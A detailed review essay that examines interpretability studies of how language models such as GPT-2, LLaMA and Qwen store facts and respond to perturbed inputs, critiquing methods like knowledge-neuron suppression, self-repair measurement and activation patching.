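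The reason the new method did better is less clear. Its clustering step is itself a form of hierarchical clustering, so the advantage probably comes from the preference for stable clusters, the check on the answer probability, or both. The paper doesn't report whether clusters from the other methods had to pass the same check. If they didn't, the check alone might explain much of the difference. A useful control would be to randomly group the same knowledge neurons and apply the check to those groups.

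By the later paper's own measure, the pairs found by the earlier search (last row of the table) barely show the behaviour that defines degeneracy. For pairs, the score is the extra damage from suppressing the second neuron. These pairs scored 1.68 and 2.98, so suppressing both neurons lowered the answer probability by only 2 or 3 percentage points more than suppressing one.

The statistical tests make small differences look more certain than they are, because they treat near-copies of the same fact as independent. All the differences are highly significant on a dataset of 34,963 facts, but the source dataset has only 4,050 distinct facts. Most of these recur in several years between 2010 and 2020, and the yearly totals add up to almost exactly 34,963. For example, "Tom Brady plays for X" appears in all 11 years. The effect sizes don't have this problem. The difference between the new method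 and hierarchical clustering was 1.12 standard deviations for GPT-2, which is large, but only 0.13 for LLaMA2-7b.

A smaller test used French facts in LLaMA2-7b. The new method averaged 11.38 and K-Means averaged 5.30. The paper calls K-Means the strongest of the earlier methods it compares, but hierarchical clustering, which the French test did not include, had a higher average than K-Means in both models.

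### Several stores, or several contributions?

Even a sudden drop doesn't prove that each component stores the fact. Suppose the correct answer has one competing answer, and its probability is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its lead in score. Five components each add 2 to $s$, and the rest of the network leaves the two answers tied. No component is a backup for another, since each adds the same amount whether or not the others are active.

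| Components still active | Lead | Answer probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | none |
| 4 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 11.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 50% |

The drop stays under 20 percent until the last component is removed, then jumps to 50 percent, as in the experiments. The GCR is about 9.5, close to the 10.06 that *Cracking Factual Knowledge* reports for five-component sets in GPT-2. The jump occurs because a probability near 1 hardly changes until most of the lead is gone.

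Such components would meet the functional definition, because any one of them is enough to keep the answer well ahead. But calling them separate stores of the same fact would be an exaggeration. One might make city names more likely and another might make words connected with Australia more likely. Either could be enough to put "Canberra" ahead without containing the fact that it is the capital.

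The published results give only probabilities, but measuring the lead itself would help to distinguish the two possibilities. If the components only add support, the lead should shrink by a similar amount each time one is switched off. If they are true backups, it should stay almost the same until the last one is switched off. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* also claims that its components help models to answer perturbed queries, a claim that needs a separate test.

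## Do these duplicate stores explain correct answers to perturbed queries?

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* tests whether interchangeable sets of neurons protect answers from perturbations. It switches the sets off and compares the answer probabilities for clean and perturbed queries. Perturbations lowered these probabilities much more when the sets were off. This is consistent with the sets protecting answers from perturbations, but we would see the same result if the neurons simply helped the model answer in general, because a weakly supported answer is easier to disrupt.

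### How the experiment worked

The experimenters used facts dated 2018 from TempLAMA, the same dataset of changing facts as before. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b to make sure the models knew these facts. Then they altered each query by replacing one element with a special marker, adding a marker, or deleting an element, at a random position. "Tom Brady plays for" might become "Tom [marker] plays for" or "Tom Brady for". (The paper doesn't specify the marker or say whether an element is a word or a token.)

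The experimenters suppressed neurons by setting either their activations or their connection weights to zero. They measured how much perturbing the query lowered the answer's probability, as a percentage of its probability for the clean query. For comparison, they suppressed an equal number of random neurons, an equal number of the fact's other knowledge neurons, or nothing. If a fact had too few other knowledge neurons, they added degenerate ones to reach that number, which should have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

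The perturbations lowered the answer probability only slightly when no neurons were suppressed. Suppressing the degenerate knowledge neurons increased the drop to roughly 30 to 50 percent, a larger drop than when the other knowledge neurons or random neurons were suppressed.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. An appendix reports how often suppression made the models fail perturbed queries that they had answered correctly when intact. Judging by the scales of its plots, the losses were less than 10 percent for GPT-2 and less than 12 percent for LLaMA2-7b. Both models therefore still answered more than 88 percent of these queries correctly without the neurons that supposedly protect them. Suppressing the other groups of neurons reduced accuracy even less.

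The experimenters also strengthened the degenerate knowledge neurons, doubling either their activations or their connection weights on perturbed queries that a model had gotten wrong. This corrected about twice as many answers as doing the same to the other knowledge neurons. However, the plots' scales show that fewer than a quarter of the wrong answers became right in any setting.

### How reliable are the effect sizes?

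An appendix table gives the differences between groups as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. In each cell below, the first number compares the degenerate knowledge neurons with the fact's other knowledge neurons, and the second compares them with random neurons.

| Model and what was changed | Suppression | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, activations | 0.47, 1.92 | 1.31, 1.38 |
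| GPT-2, weights | 0.46, 2.07 | 0.54, 1.57 |
| LLaMA2-7b, activations | 0.55, 2.14 | 0.60, 1.43 |
| LLaMA2-7b, weights | 1.11, 2.15 | 0.79, 1.33 |

Suppressing these neurons has a very different effect from suppressing random neurons, but in most cases only a moderately different effect from suppressing other knowledge neurons. The effect therefore seems to depend less on the neurons being interchangeable stores than on their being knowledge neurons.

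The table's figures for doubling don't match the text of the same appendix. The text gives 1.73 where the table has 1.31, and a range of 1.83 to 2.11 for the comparisons with random neurons. The table is more likely to be right, because its effect sizes agree with the test statistics beside them. For two groups of $n$ observations each, the t-statistic is $t = d\sqrt{n/2}$, where $d$ is the effect size, so we can calculate $n$ from $t$ and $d$. All four GPT-2 comparisons imply about 560 observations per group, and all four LLaMA2-7b comparisons imply about 87. The suppression figures imply about 3,350, which matches the 3,348 facts dated 2018.

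If the 87 observations are queries, doubling the neurons corrected at most about 21 of LLaMA2-7b's answers, compared with about 10 for the other knowledge neurons. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* acknowledges that this part of the experiment used little data.

Even the table's values for doubling are hard to reconcile with the plots. Doubling GPT-2's activations corrected less than 12.5 percent of the wrong answers. If each observation were one query, either corrected or not, a success rate of 12 percent against zero would give an effect size of about 0.5, not 1.38. The observations may be averages over many altered versions of each query, but the paper doesn't say so.

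### Which clean probability does the formula use?

Suppressing every store of a fact should also lower the probability of the correct answer to the clean query. It did in the experiment described in the previous section, where that probability fell by roughly 40 to 60 percent. An earlier preprint of *Cracking Factual Knowledge* reports an average drop of 55.6 percent for GPT-2. The interpretation of the perturbed-query result therefore depends heavily on whether the formula uses the clean-query probability from before or after suppression.

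In the earlier example, a perturbation lowers the answer probability from 0.60 to 0.54, a fall of 10 percent. If suppression halves both probabilities, to 0.30 and 0.27, the fall is 55 percent when measured from the original clean probability of 0.60, but still 10 percent when measured from the clean probability after suppression. On the first calculation, a reported fall of 30 to 50 percent would be no evidence of specific protection, since general damage alone could produce it. On the second, a fall of 40 percent would mean that the perturbed probability was 0.18 instead of 0.27, so suppression did extra harm to the perturbed query.

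The preprint makes the intended calculation clear. It describes calculating the models' probabilities for both the clean and the perturbed query after suppression. The published version is slightly less explicit but implies the same. The reported percentage is then 1 minus retention after suppression. Subtracting the small fall seen without suppression gives the score $S$ of the specificity test. On this reading, the degenerate knowledge neurons pass the test by a wide margin, unlike Gemma's typo neurons.

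We can't be certain that the software followed the printed formula. A probability can't fall by more than 100 percent, but several average falls in the preprint's results for suppressing the stores do, including 118.1 percent for K-Means clusters in GPT-2 and 125.5 percent for the new method in LLaMA2-7b. The published paper leaves out the set sizes that produced these figures. Only the code could show how they came about, and according to the paper it "will soon be available".

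The perturbed-query experiment also had an exclusion rule like the one in the suppression experiment, which could likewise make the average harm look larger.

### Could weaker answers explain the result?

The specificity test can give a misleading result when the answer probability starts close to 1. Let $s$ be the log-odds of the correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other answers. The log-odds correspond to the lead in the previous section's example, and the same formula converts them into a probability.

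Suppose a perturbation always lowers $s$ by 1, whichever neurons are active. Suppressing neurons also lowers $s$, by an amount that depends on how much those neurons generally support the answer. In this model, no neuron has a role specific to perturbations.

| Neurons suppressed | $s$, clean and perturbed | Probability, clean and perturbed | Fall due to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3 | 0.982, 0.953 | 3% |
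| Random | 3.8, 2.8 | 0.978, 0.943 | 4% |
| Other knowledge neurons | 2, 1 | 0.881, 0.731 | 17% |
| Degenerate knowledge neurons | 0, −1 | 0.500, 0.269 | 46% |

These invented numbers reproduce the main findings. The perturbation does little harm to the intact model, and its effect grows with the importance of the suppressed neurons. With the degenerate knowledge neurons suppressed, the perturbation lowers the probability of the correct answer by 46 percent, within the reported range. Suppression alone roughly halves that probability for the clean query, as it did in the earlier experiment. The numbers are also consistent with the small loss of accuracy, because an answer with a probability of 0.27 can still be the most probable if the remaining probability is divided among many wrong answers.

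A small perturbation has almost no visible effect when the starting probability is near 1. Such high starting probabilities are likely here because the models went through the training data 50 times during fine-tuning, according to the paper's settings.

The experimenters matched the groups by number of neurons, but they needed to match them by how much turning off each group hurts the model's answers to clean queries. Reporting the log-odds of the correct answer would also help. If the degenerate knowledge neurons specifically protect against noise, a perturbation should lower the log-odds more when they are off than when they are on. If they only support the answer, the perturbation should lower the log-odds by about the same amount in both cases.

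Suppressing an equal number of random neurons is a particularly weak control because a few neurons can be essential to everything a model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised its perplexity from single digits to tens of thousands, and switching off seven in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct raised its perplexity into the millions. A random sample of the same size would almost never include such neurons, but a search for influential neurons might. Showing that suppression doesn't affect the model's performance on unrelated facts and ordinary text would rule this out, but the perturbed-query experiment doesn't report either check.

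The doubling results have a similar problem. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* found that doubling the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons makes the correct answer more likely even on clean queries. The experimenter also has to know the right answer in advance, so correcting an answer this way doesn't show that the model can use these neurons to work out what a damaged question means.

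The paper's preprint concludes that the neurons "can help [pretrained language models] cope with input interference", but the published version says only that they relate to robustness. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because neurons that support an answer in general will also make it harder to change.

### Markers and deletions are not typos

The preprint cites spelling mistakes and missing characters as reasons for studying perturbed queries, but its experiment includes neither. Replacing "Brady" with a marker removes all of the name's letters, and adding a marker leaves every word intact. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether duplicate stores help with misspelled words.

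Some of the alterations probably also change the right answer, because the queries are short and losing one word can remove essential information. In "Tom plays for", "Tom" could be any of thousands of people, so the New England Patriots are no longer the only reasonable answer. If the model still names them, it may be repeating a sentence from fine-tuning rather than recovering the meaning of the question. Romanou and colleagues checked that altered queries kept their meaning, but this paper doesn't report such a check.

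GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA2-7b (2023) are also old and small by current standards. The preprint acknowledges that larger models need testing, but still infers that degeneracy increases with a model's complexity, partly because suppression did more harm in LLaMA2-7b than in GPT-2. Two models that differ in size, design and training data can't establish that relationship.

No one appears to have directly replicated the perturbed-query experiment on newer models. Later research has mostly examined the experiment's assumptions, especially whether knowledge neurons store facts and whether the same neurons are involved when the wording changes.

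### Do knowledge neurons hold knowledge?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the idea that feed-forward layers store facts an oversimplification at best. They applied the standard method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar. Using 1,000 sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", they looked for the neurons that helped BERT choose between "this", "that", "these" and "those".

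The method traced grammatical number to two neurons, one for singular words and one for plural words. Suppressing these neurons also changed the probabilities of other words that express number. The method therefore finds a small group of neurons as readily for a rule of grammar as for a fact like the capital of Ireland, so finding such a group doesn't show that those neurons store a fact.

Editing these neurons usually shifted probabilities without changing the model's top answer. Similarly, in the perturbed-query experiment, probabilities fell sharply but accuracy fell only slightly. Niu and colleagues also found that the method picks up superficial cues, such as how often words occur together.

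Niu and colleagues then examined ROME, which edits feed-forward weights to change a fact. If an edit makes a model name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country Rome is the capital of. A model that knows that dentists treat toothaches should also know that they treat tooth pain. ROME's edits failed both kinds of test. They conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns make particular words more or less likely in particular contexts.

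Further evidence comes from GPT-2, one of the two models in the perturbed-query experiment. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, ran the knowledge-neuron method on the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, using 20 prompts. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of the prompts, though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". If these neurons each stored a particular fact, the highest-scoring ones should vary more from prompt to prompt.

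Setting each prompt's 20 highest-scoring neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. According to Balogh, these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", and removing them gives information supplied by attention more influence on the output. The experiment covered only one layer and 20 prompts, so it provides little evidence about facts stored elsewhere in the network, but it does show that a high attribution score can be a poor guide to what a neuron does.

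*Cracking Factual Knowledge* accepts that the theory of knowledge neurons has limits but argues that analyses based on it often give meaningful results. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) offers some support for this. It studies models that handle both images and text, and reports that its method finds neurons whose suppression impairs a target piece of knowledge while largely sparing the rest. A rival method spared other knowledge even better but impaired the target less.

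The objection also matters less for robustness than for claims about knowledge. A group of neurons that makes "Patriots" more likely could help a model answer a damaged question about Tom Brady, whether or not we call its contents knowledge. But if the objection is right, the experiment is evidence that a word is harder to suppress when more neurons promote it, rather than evidence that the model stores several copies of a fact and uses another when a perturbation blocks one.

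### Do different wordings use different neurons?

A typo changes a question's wording, so it matters whether a model uses the same neurons for every wording. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models often use different neurons for different wordings of the same question. This challenges the idea of fixed stores, and it comes from five researchers who all worked on *Cracking Factual Knowledge* too.

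They located the knowledge neurons for several wordings of each fact and calculated a consistency score:

$$CS = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

Suppose three wordings lead to the neuron sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {d, e}. Only one of the five neurons, b, appears in more than one set, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

Chen and colleagues located neurons with three methods and classified facts with low scores as inconsistent. In GPT-2, 42 percent of facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 55 percent in LLaMA2-7b and 77 percent in LLaMA3-8b. These percentages depend on the threshold, but scores were low even for facts classified as consistent, which averaged no more than 0.25. Inconsistent facts averaged 0.03 to 0.04.

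The low scores could reflect errors in locating the neurons. All three methods are variants of integrated gradients, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error. To check this, the experimenters zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording and tested whether the model lost the fact under other wordings too. A score of 1 would mean the fact was completely erased.

| Model and type of fact | Original wording | Other wordings |
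|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, consistent | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2, inconsistent | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA3-8b, consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA3-8b, inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 |

For inconsistent facts, the effect hardly carried over to other wordings, so the differences between the sets can't be just noise. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score on other wordings to 0.40 in LLaMA3-8b, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, so the damage extended beyond that one fact.

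Chen and colleagues propose "query localization", in which knowledge neurons are tied to queries rather than facts, and attention selects the neurons suited to each query. If they are right, apparent duplicates of a fact could be different sets of neurons that lead to the same answer, each used for a different phrasing of the query.

If a perturbation changed the wording enough to make the model retrieve the answer by a different route, suppressing the neurons found for the clean query should harm the clean query more than the perturbed one, and retention should rise. In the experiment in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, retention fell. Perhaps a single marker doesn't change the route, or perhaps suppression weakened the answer enough to outweigh any such change. Locating the neurons separately for the clean and perturbed versions of each query would help decide between these explanations, but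 the paper doesn't report doing so.

Some neurons depend less on wording. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) studied skill neurons, which carry information about how to do a task instead of a single fact. On a paraphrase-recognition task, neurons selected with one set of instructions and examples worked almost as well with others, but much less well when the required answer words changed. The drop with new answer words fits the view of Niu and colleagues that such neurons are tied to the expression of particular words, but the results with new instructions and examples suggest that a reworded question doesn't always require different neurons.

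### Do other parts compensate?

When researchers switch off part of a model, later parts sometimes change their output and make up for the loss. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look dispensable. It could also make a fact look as if it were stored in several places.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving aside its influence on later components. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared the change in the final score with the change in the direct effect:

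$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing that contribution lowers the final score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads from GPT-2, Llama 7B and Pythia one at a time and found self-repair in many of the later layers. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the removal, and the model did better without the head.

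Part of self-repair does not come from backup components. Before producing its output, a model rescales its final representation according to the representation's overall size. Removing a head often makes the representation smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, including the other contributions to the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. In the smallest Pythia model they tested, they examined the tokens on which one head had the largest direct effect. Setting the head's output to zero caused the enlargement on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text did so on about 91 percent. Experiments that set components to zero, as *Cracking Factual Knowledge* does, may therefore be especially prone to this effect.

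Some feed-forward neurons also contribute. They normally cancel part of what earlier components have written, but they cancel less when an earlier component is switched off. The neurons involved differ between prompts.

Self-repair could also explain the sudden drop when the last store is turned off. After the first few sets of neurons are turned off, other components may partly compensate, until the loss becomes too large for them to cover. In that case, the model was responding to the damage rather than drawing on several copies of the fact that it held before the experiment began.

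Self-repair could also explain why suppression did more harm to perturbed queries. Later components may have enough information to compensate for the suppressed neurons when the query is clean, but they have less when it is perturbed. The suppressed neurons would then appear to protect the model from noise, when in fact the remaining components were just less able to replace them on perturbed queries.

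This explanation is still speculative, because Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads, not sets of feed-forward neurons, and used ordinary text without deliberate perturbations. Researchers could test it by measuring the direct effect of every remaining component before and after suppressing a store, on both the clean and the perturbed query. The remaining stores, if independent, should contribute about as much after suppression as before. If other components contribute much more after suppression, and the increase is larger on clean queries, self-repair is the better explanation.

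## Where in the network does a perturbation do its damage?

Studies of typo neurons and duplicate stores start with a component and test whether it matters. Researchers can also start with the perturbation and follow it through the layers. They compare the hidden states of the clean and perturbed runs at each layer, then use activation patching to restore clean states at chosen places and see whether the correct answer returns. The comparison and the patching often point to different layers.

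### Measuring how far the hidden states move

Many experiments compare clean and perturbed states by cosine similarity, one vector at a time. Chan and colleagues used two measures that cover all of a text's token positions at once.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of hidden states from the same layer, one from the clean run and one from the perturbed run, with a row for each position. CKA is high if positions that resemble each other in the clean run also resemble each other in the perturbed run. If $a_c$ and $\tilde{a}_c$ are the two tables after subtracting each column's average,

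$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert a_c^{\top}\tilde{a}_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert a_c^{\top}a_c\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde{a}_c^{\top}\tilde{a}_c\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Suppose each state is a single number, and three positions have the states 1, 2 and 3 in the clean run. If they become 10, 20 and 30, CKA is 1, because the pattern is the same. If they become 2, 1 and 3, it falls to 0.25. CKA also ignores rotations of the whole table, although later layers read information from particular directions. A CKA of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee the same answer.

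Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a cloud of points spreads out locally. A crumpled sheet of paper fills part of a three-dimensional room, but its intrinsic dimension is 2. Chan and colleagues estimated it from the distances between each token's state and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln\left(r_2^{(i)}/r_1^{(i)}\right)}$$

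where $N$ is the number of states. If the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, $d$ is about 1.4. If it is only 10 percent further, $d$ is about 10, since a point in a high-dimensional cloud has many neighbours at similar distances.

### Six perturbations in GPT-2 and Qwen

Chan and colleagues applied six perturbations to 300 Wikipedia passages. The passages have no questions or right answers, so the study measures disruption to ordinary text prediction. The table gives two output measures for the smallest GPT-2. Divergence is the edit distance between the texts the model generates after the clean and perturbed passages, from 0 (identical) to 1. Loss is the average negative log probability per token, and it was 3.92 for clean text.

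| Perturbation | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

The rows don't represent equal amounts of damage, because the first two rates are per character.

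The two measures also rank the perturbations differently. At 30 percent, random tokens caused the highest loss but much less divergence than typos. The loss probably includes predictions of the inserted tokens, and a good model should assign random tokens low probability. For random characters, the loss fell to 6.73 when the rate rose to 50 percent, which would be odd if the model were predicting the same clean text each time.

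Random characters and typos gave the lowest CKA, while shuffling left it fairly high. But typos usually shift the positions of later tokens, and Chan and colleagues warn that their figures for typos reflect both this misalignment and real changes in the representations. At higher rates, random characters and typos lowered intrinsic dimension in the early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other perturbation.

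*Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, an earlier analysis by the paper's co-author emilyzfliu, used cosine similarity to study the smallest GPT-2. Even light character noise reduced similarity in the early layers to about 0.7, compared with about 0.95 for light token replacement or shuffling. With replaced tokens, similarity dropped most sharply around layers 6 and 7 of 12. Character noise seems to do much of its damage at the tokenizer, before the first layer, while a wrong token affects the rest of the text more gradually as the layers combine positions. The character-noise figures have the same alignment problem as CKA.

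### Which attention heads respond?

Chan and colleagues scored the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 on four functions: attending to the previous token, attending to an earlier copy of the current token, attending to the token that followed that copy (induction), and copying the attended token into the output. They then measured how much more widely each head spread its attention when 30 percent of the text was perturbed.

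Heads with high induction scores tended to spread their attention more, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.61 across the six perturbations. For previous-token heads, the correlation was negative, reaching −0.67 under shuffling. This is probably because induction relies on repeated text, which perturbations break up, while a previous-token head can attend to the previous position whatever token is there.

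These changes in attention didn't identify the heads whose clean output was most useful. Chan and colleagues patched each head's clean output into the perturbed run, one head at a time. Recovery of the loss correlated most strongly with the head's copying score, at 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. The correlations with induction score were −0.15 and −0.02. The link with copying remained after they accounted for each head's layer and the overall strength of its output. However, they acknowledge that copying heads may have more influence on the output in general, so the study doesn't show that these heads have a special role under perturbation.

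In one analysis, emilyzfliu switched off the heads whose attention had changed the most. There were tentative signs that some of these heads made the output worse under perturbation and others made it better, so how much a head's attention changed didn't indicate whether it helped or hurt.

### What carries over from GPT-2 to Qwen?

The most consistent finding across the two model families is that HotFlip's replacement tokens do more harm than random ones. In the smallest GPT-2, HotFlip also lowered CKA and raised intrinsic dimension more than random replacement did. The attention-head analysis covered only that model, so its results for copying and induction may not apply to Qwen.

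Replacing tokens raised average loss less in the GPT-2 family than in the Qwen family, even though it changed the intrinsic dimension of GPT-2's states more. On clean text, GPT-2's loss was 0.59 higher than Qwen's. With 5 percent of tokens replaced, it was still 0.44 higher, but it had risen by about 0.15 less than Qwen's. At 30 percent, it had risen by 0.86 less. This comparison is only suggestive, because the families use different tokenizers and the models differ in size.

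### Disturbances that fade and disturbances that grow

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* follows six perturbations through five newer models as they solve maths problems. To avoid matching individual tokens, it averages the hidden states over all positions and defines the disturbance at layer $l$ as

$$D^{(l)} = 1 - \cos\left(\bar{h}^{(l)}_{\text{clean}},\, \bar{h}^{(l)}_{\text{perturbed}}\right)$$

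Averaging can hide a large change at a few important positions. The table gives the share of the initial disturbance that had disappeared by the last layer. The first column covers typos, scanning errors, altered spaces, changed capitals and speech-like errors.

| Model | Five perturbations | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 34.5–60.0% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.0–38.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0–3.5% | 34.5% |
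| Mistral 7B | 0.0–4.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0–5.2% | 39.8% |

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma, the disturbance spikes at the start and the model then suppresses part of it. In the other three, it builds up towards the output. Growth should make the suppressed share negative, so the zeros for these three suggest that the experimenters cut off negative values. The growth is clearer in another comparison, where Llama-3-8B's disturbance was on average 5.3 times as large in the deepest third of its layers as in the shallowest third.

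This ratio rose with model size, from 1.6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 2.9 in the 7B and 4.1 in the 14B version. Larger models in a family usually keep more of their accuracy under typos, so a disturbance that grows with depth does not by itself show that a model is fragile. In the two models tested, Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the profile across layers hardly changed between maths, general knowledge and reasoning tasks, so it seems to depend more on the model than on the task.

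### A large change can be harmless

In a further test with inserted characters, swapped characters and keyboard slips, the final disturbance to Llama-3-8B's states was 0.066 to 0.105, about four times that of Phi-3.5 (0.016 to 0.023). But Llama still correctly answered 87 to 90 percent of the problems it had solved without these errors, compared with 60 to 72 percent for Phi.

A perturbation's effect on the answer depends on whether it changes the information that later layers use. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the answer is right if the second is positive and wrong if it is negative. If the clean state is (3, 1), a perturbation that changes it to (−3, 1) is a disturbance of 1.8 on the scale above, but the answer stays right. A change to (3, −0.2) makes the answer wrong, although the disturbance is only 0.07.

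Cosine values can mean different things in different models, which weakens the comparison between Llama and Phi. If one model gives even unrelated texts similar average states, any perturbation will seem to change its states very little. A baseline measuring the similarity between unrelated problems in each model would help.

Within a single model, the size of the disturbance is somewhat related to whether the model fails. In Phi-3.5, problems that the model got wrong after perturbation had larger disturbances in the deepest layers than problems it still solved, by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most perturbations. With a difference of 0.5, a randomly chosen failure would have a larger disturbance than a randomly chosen success about 64 percent of the time, assuming both groups follow a normal distribution. The two groups barely differed through the first 15 layers.

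In Garg and Beck's small number-sequence model, the final states had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the clean states when the model answered correctly and about 0.40 when it failed. The separation was much less clear in the five language models they tested. There, states that led to right and wrong answers were often equally close to the clean ones, especially after milder damage such as shuffled letters.

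Garg and Beck also trained classifiers on the full hidden state. From the earliest layers on, these distinguished damaged queries from clean ones almost perfectly, even though the model still answered many damaged queries correctly. Predicting failure was harder. A classifier that read only the first layer's state ranked a failure as riskier than a success 75 to 80 percent of the time. This figure combines light and heavy damage, so the classifier may have relied partly on recognising how badly the query was damaged.

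### Which layers bring the answer back?

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* also patches one layer at a time. Patching restored the most lost answers at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B. Layers with more disturbance tended to benefit less from patching, with correlations of −0.88 in Phi and −0.72 in Llama. The negative correlation is surprising for Phi, since its disturbance also starts high. That early spike probably fades after the very first layers, before most of the layers where patching worked best.

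The correlations rest on little independent evidence. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that the experimenters estimate an effective sample size of only three to five per model. They also exclude Gemma, where the correlation was positive (0.39), because patching was unreliable there: restoring every layer at once recovered only 60 percent of its lost answers, below the 80 percent they required. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral failed the same check. Qwen2.5-14B passed with 85 percent, and the best single layer to restore was layer 23 of 48, well past the early layers.

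The method may also favour early layers regardless of where the error arises. If the patch restores the whole question at layer 2, nearly all later layers work from clean information. A patch at layer 30 leaves the earlier layers' representations of the damaged question unchanged, and the model uses them again for every token of its written solution. Early patches should therefore restore more answers even if the error arises in a middle layer. In a model whose disturbance grows with depth, this alone could produce a negative correlation.

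The experimenters then tried to repair the models by training adapters, which are small additions to the weights, in different groups of layers. Adapters in the deepest layers changed accuracy on perturbed problems by 0.2 to 1.1 points in Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The worst placements, in the early and middle layers, lowered it by 5 to 8 points. Patching inserts the exact clean state into a damaged run, but an adapter changes how the model processes every input, including clean ones.

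The paper concludes that the layers identified by its diagnostics are the worst places for adapters, but its results for Phi-3.5 fit this poorly. Adapters in layers 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, which include the layers where patching worked best, each lowered the score by about 1 point. Adapters in layers 10 to 14 performed worst.

### When patching fails

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) also patched models solving maths problems. They changed the characters' names or rewrote numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars", then restored the clean states at the positions that differed. This recovered 43 of 60 lost answers in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral 7B and none of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that errors are localised in Llama but spread across layers in the other two models.

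The zero for Qwen is hard to believe. Restoring the altered positions in the first layers nearly recreates the original question, so it should recover most answers in any model. Rewriting numbers can change the token count, so the clean states may have ended up in the wrong positions. The five-model study also found patching unreliable in some models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B.

The result for Llama has a different problem. Han and colleagues also set the output of one feed-forward layer at a time to zero, which adds no information about the original question. This fixed the answer for at least one layer in 46 of the same 60 problems. Many of these answers may have been so close to a tie that almost any change could tip them. Patching in random values can help control for this, and in Qwen2.5-14B it restored 20.5 percent of lost answers.

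Their flip rates also need checking. Mistral reportedly went from right to wrong on 63 percent of the problems with rewritten numbers, so it must have solved at least 63 percent of the originals. But a later version of the same model solved only 59.6 percent of clean problems in the five-model study. The problems differ, which may explain the gap, but misread answers could also have inflated the flip rate.

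The type of perturbation may affect which layers matter. *Lost in Reordering* (Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues, 2026) rearranged phrases in Hindi and Malayalam maths problems without changing their meaning. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, Gemma-2-9B-it's accuracy on the Hindi problems fell from 76 to 62 percent. Patching helped most in the intermediate layers. This makes sense if the early layers mainly assemble words, because reordering leaves every word intact.

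### What can patching establish?

If restoring a clean state brings the correct answer back, that state is sufficient to recover the answer in that run. The mistake may still have come from an earlier layer, because the clean state at layer 8 contains the work of all the layers before it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this result also doesn't show that the state is necessary. To test that, researchers have to patch the state from the perturbed run into the clean one and check whether the model still answers correctly.

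The two directions, restoring and damaging, can give different results. Suppose typos damage both words in "young swan". If the model needs both words to answer "cygnet", restoring only one won't bring the answer back, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither matters. If either word is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging one in the clean query doesn't change the answer. Self-repair can hide a component's importance in the same way.

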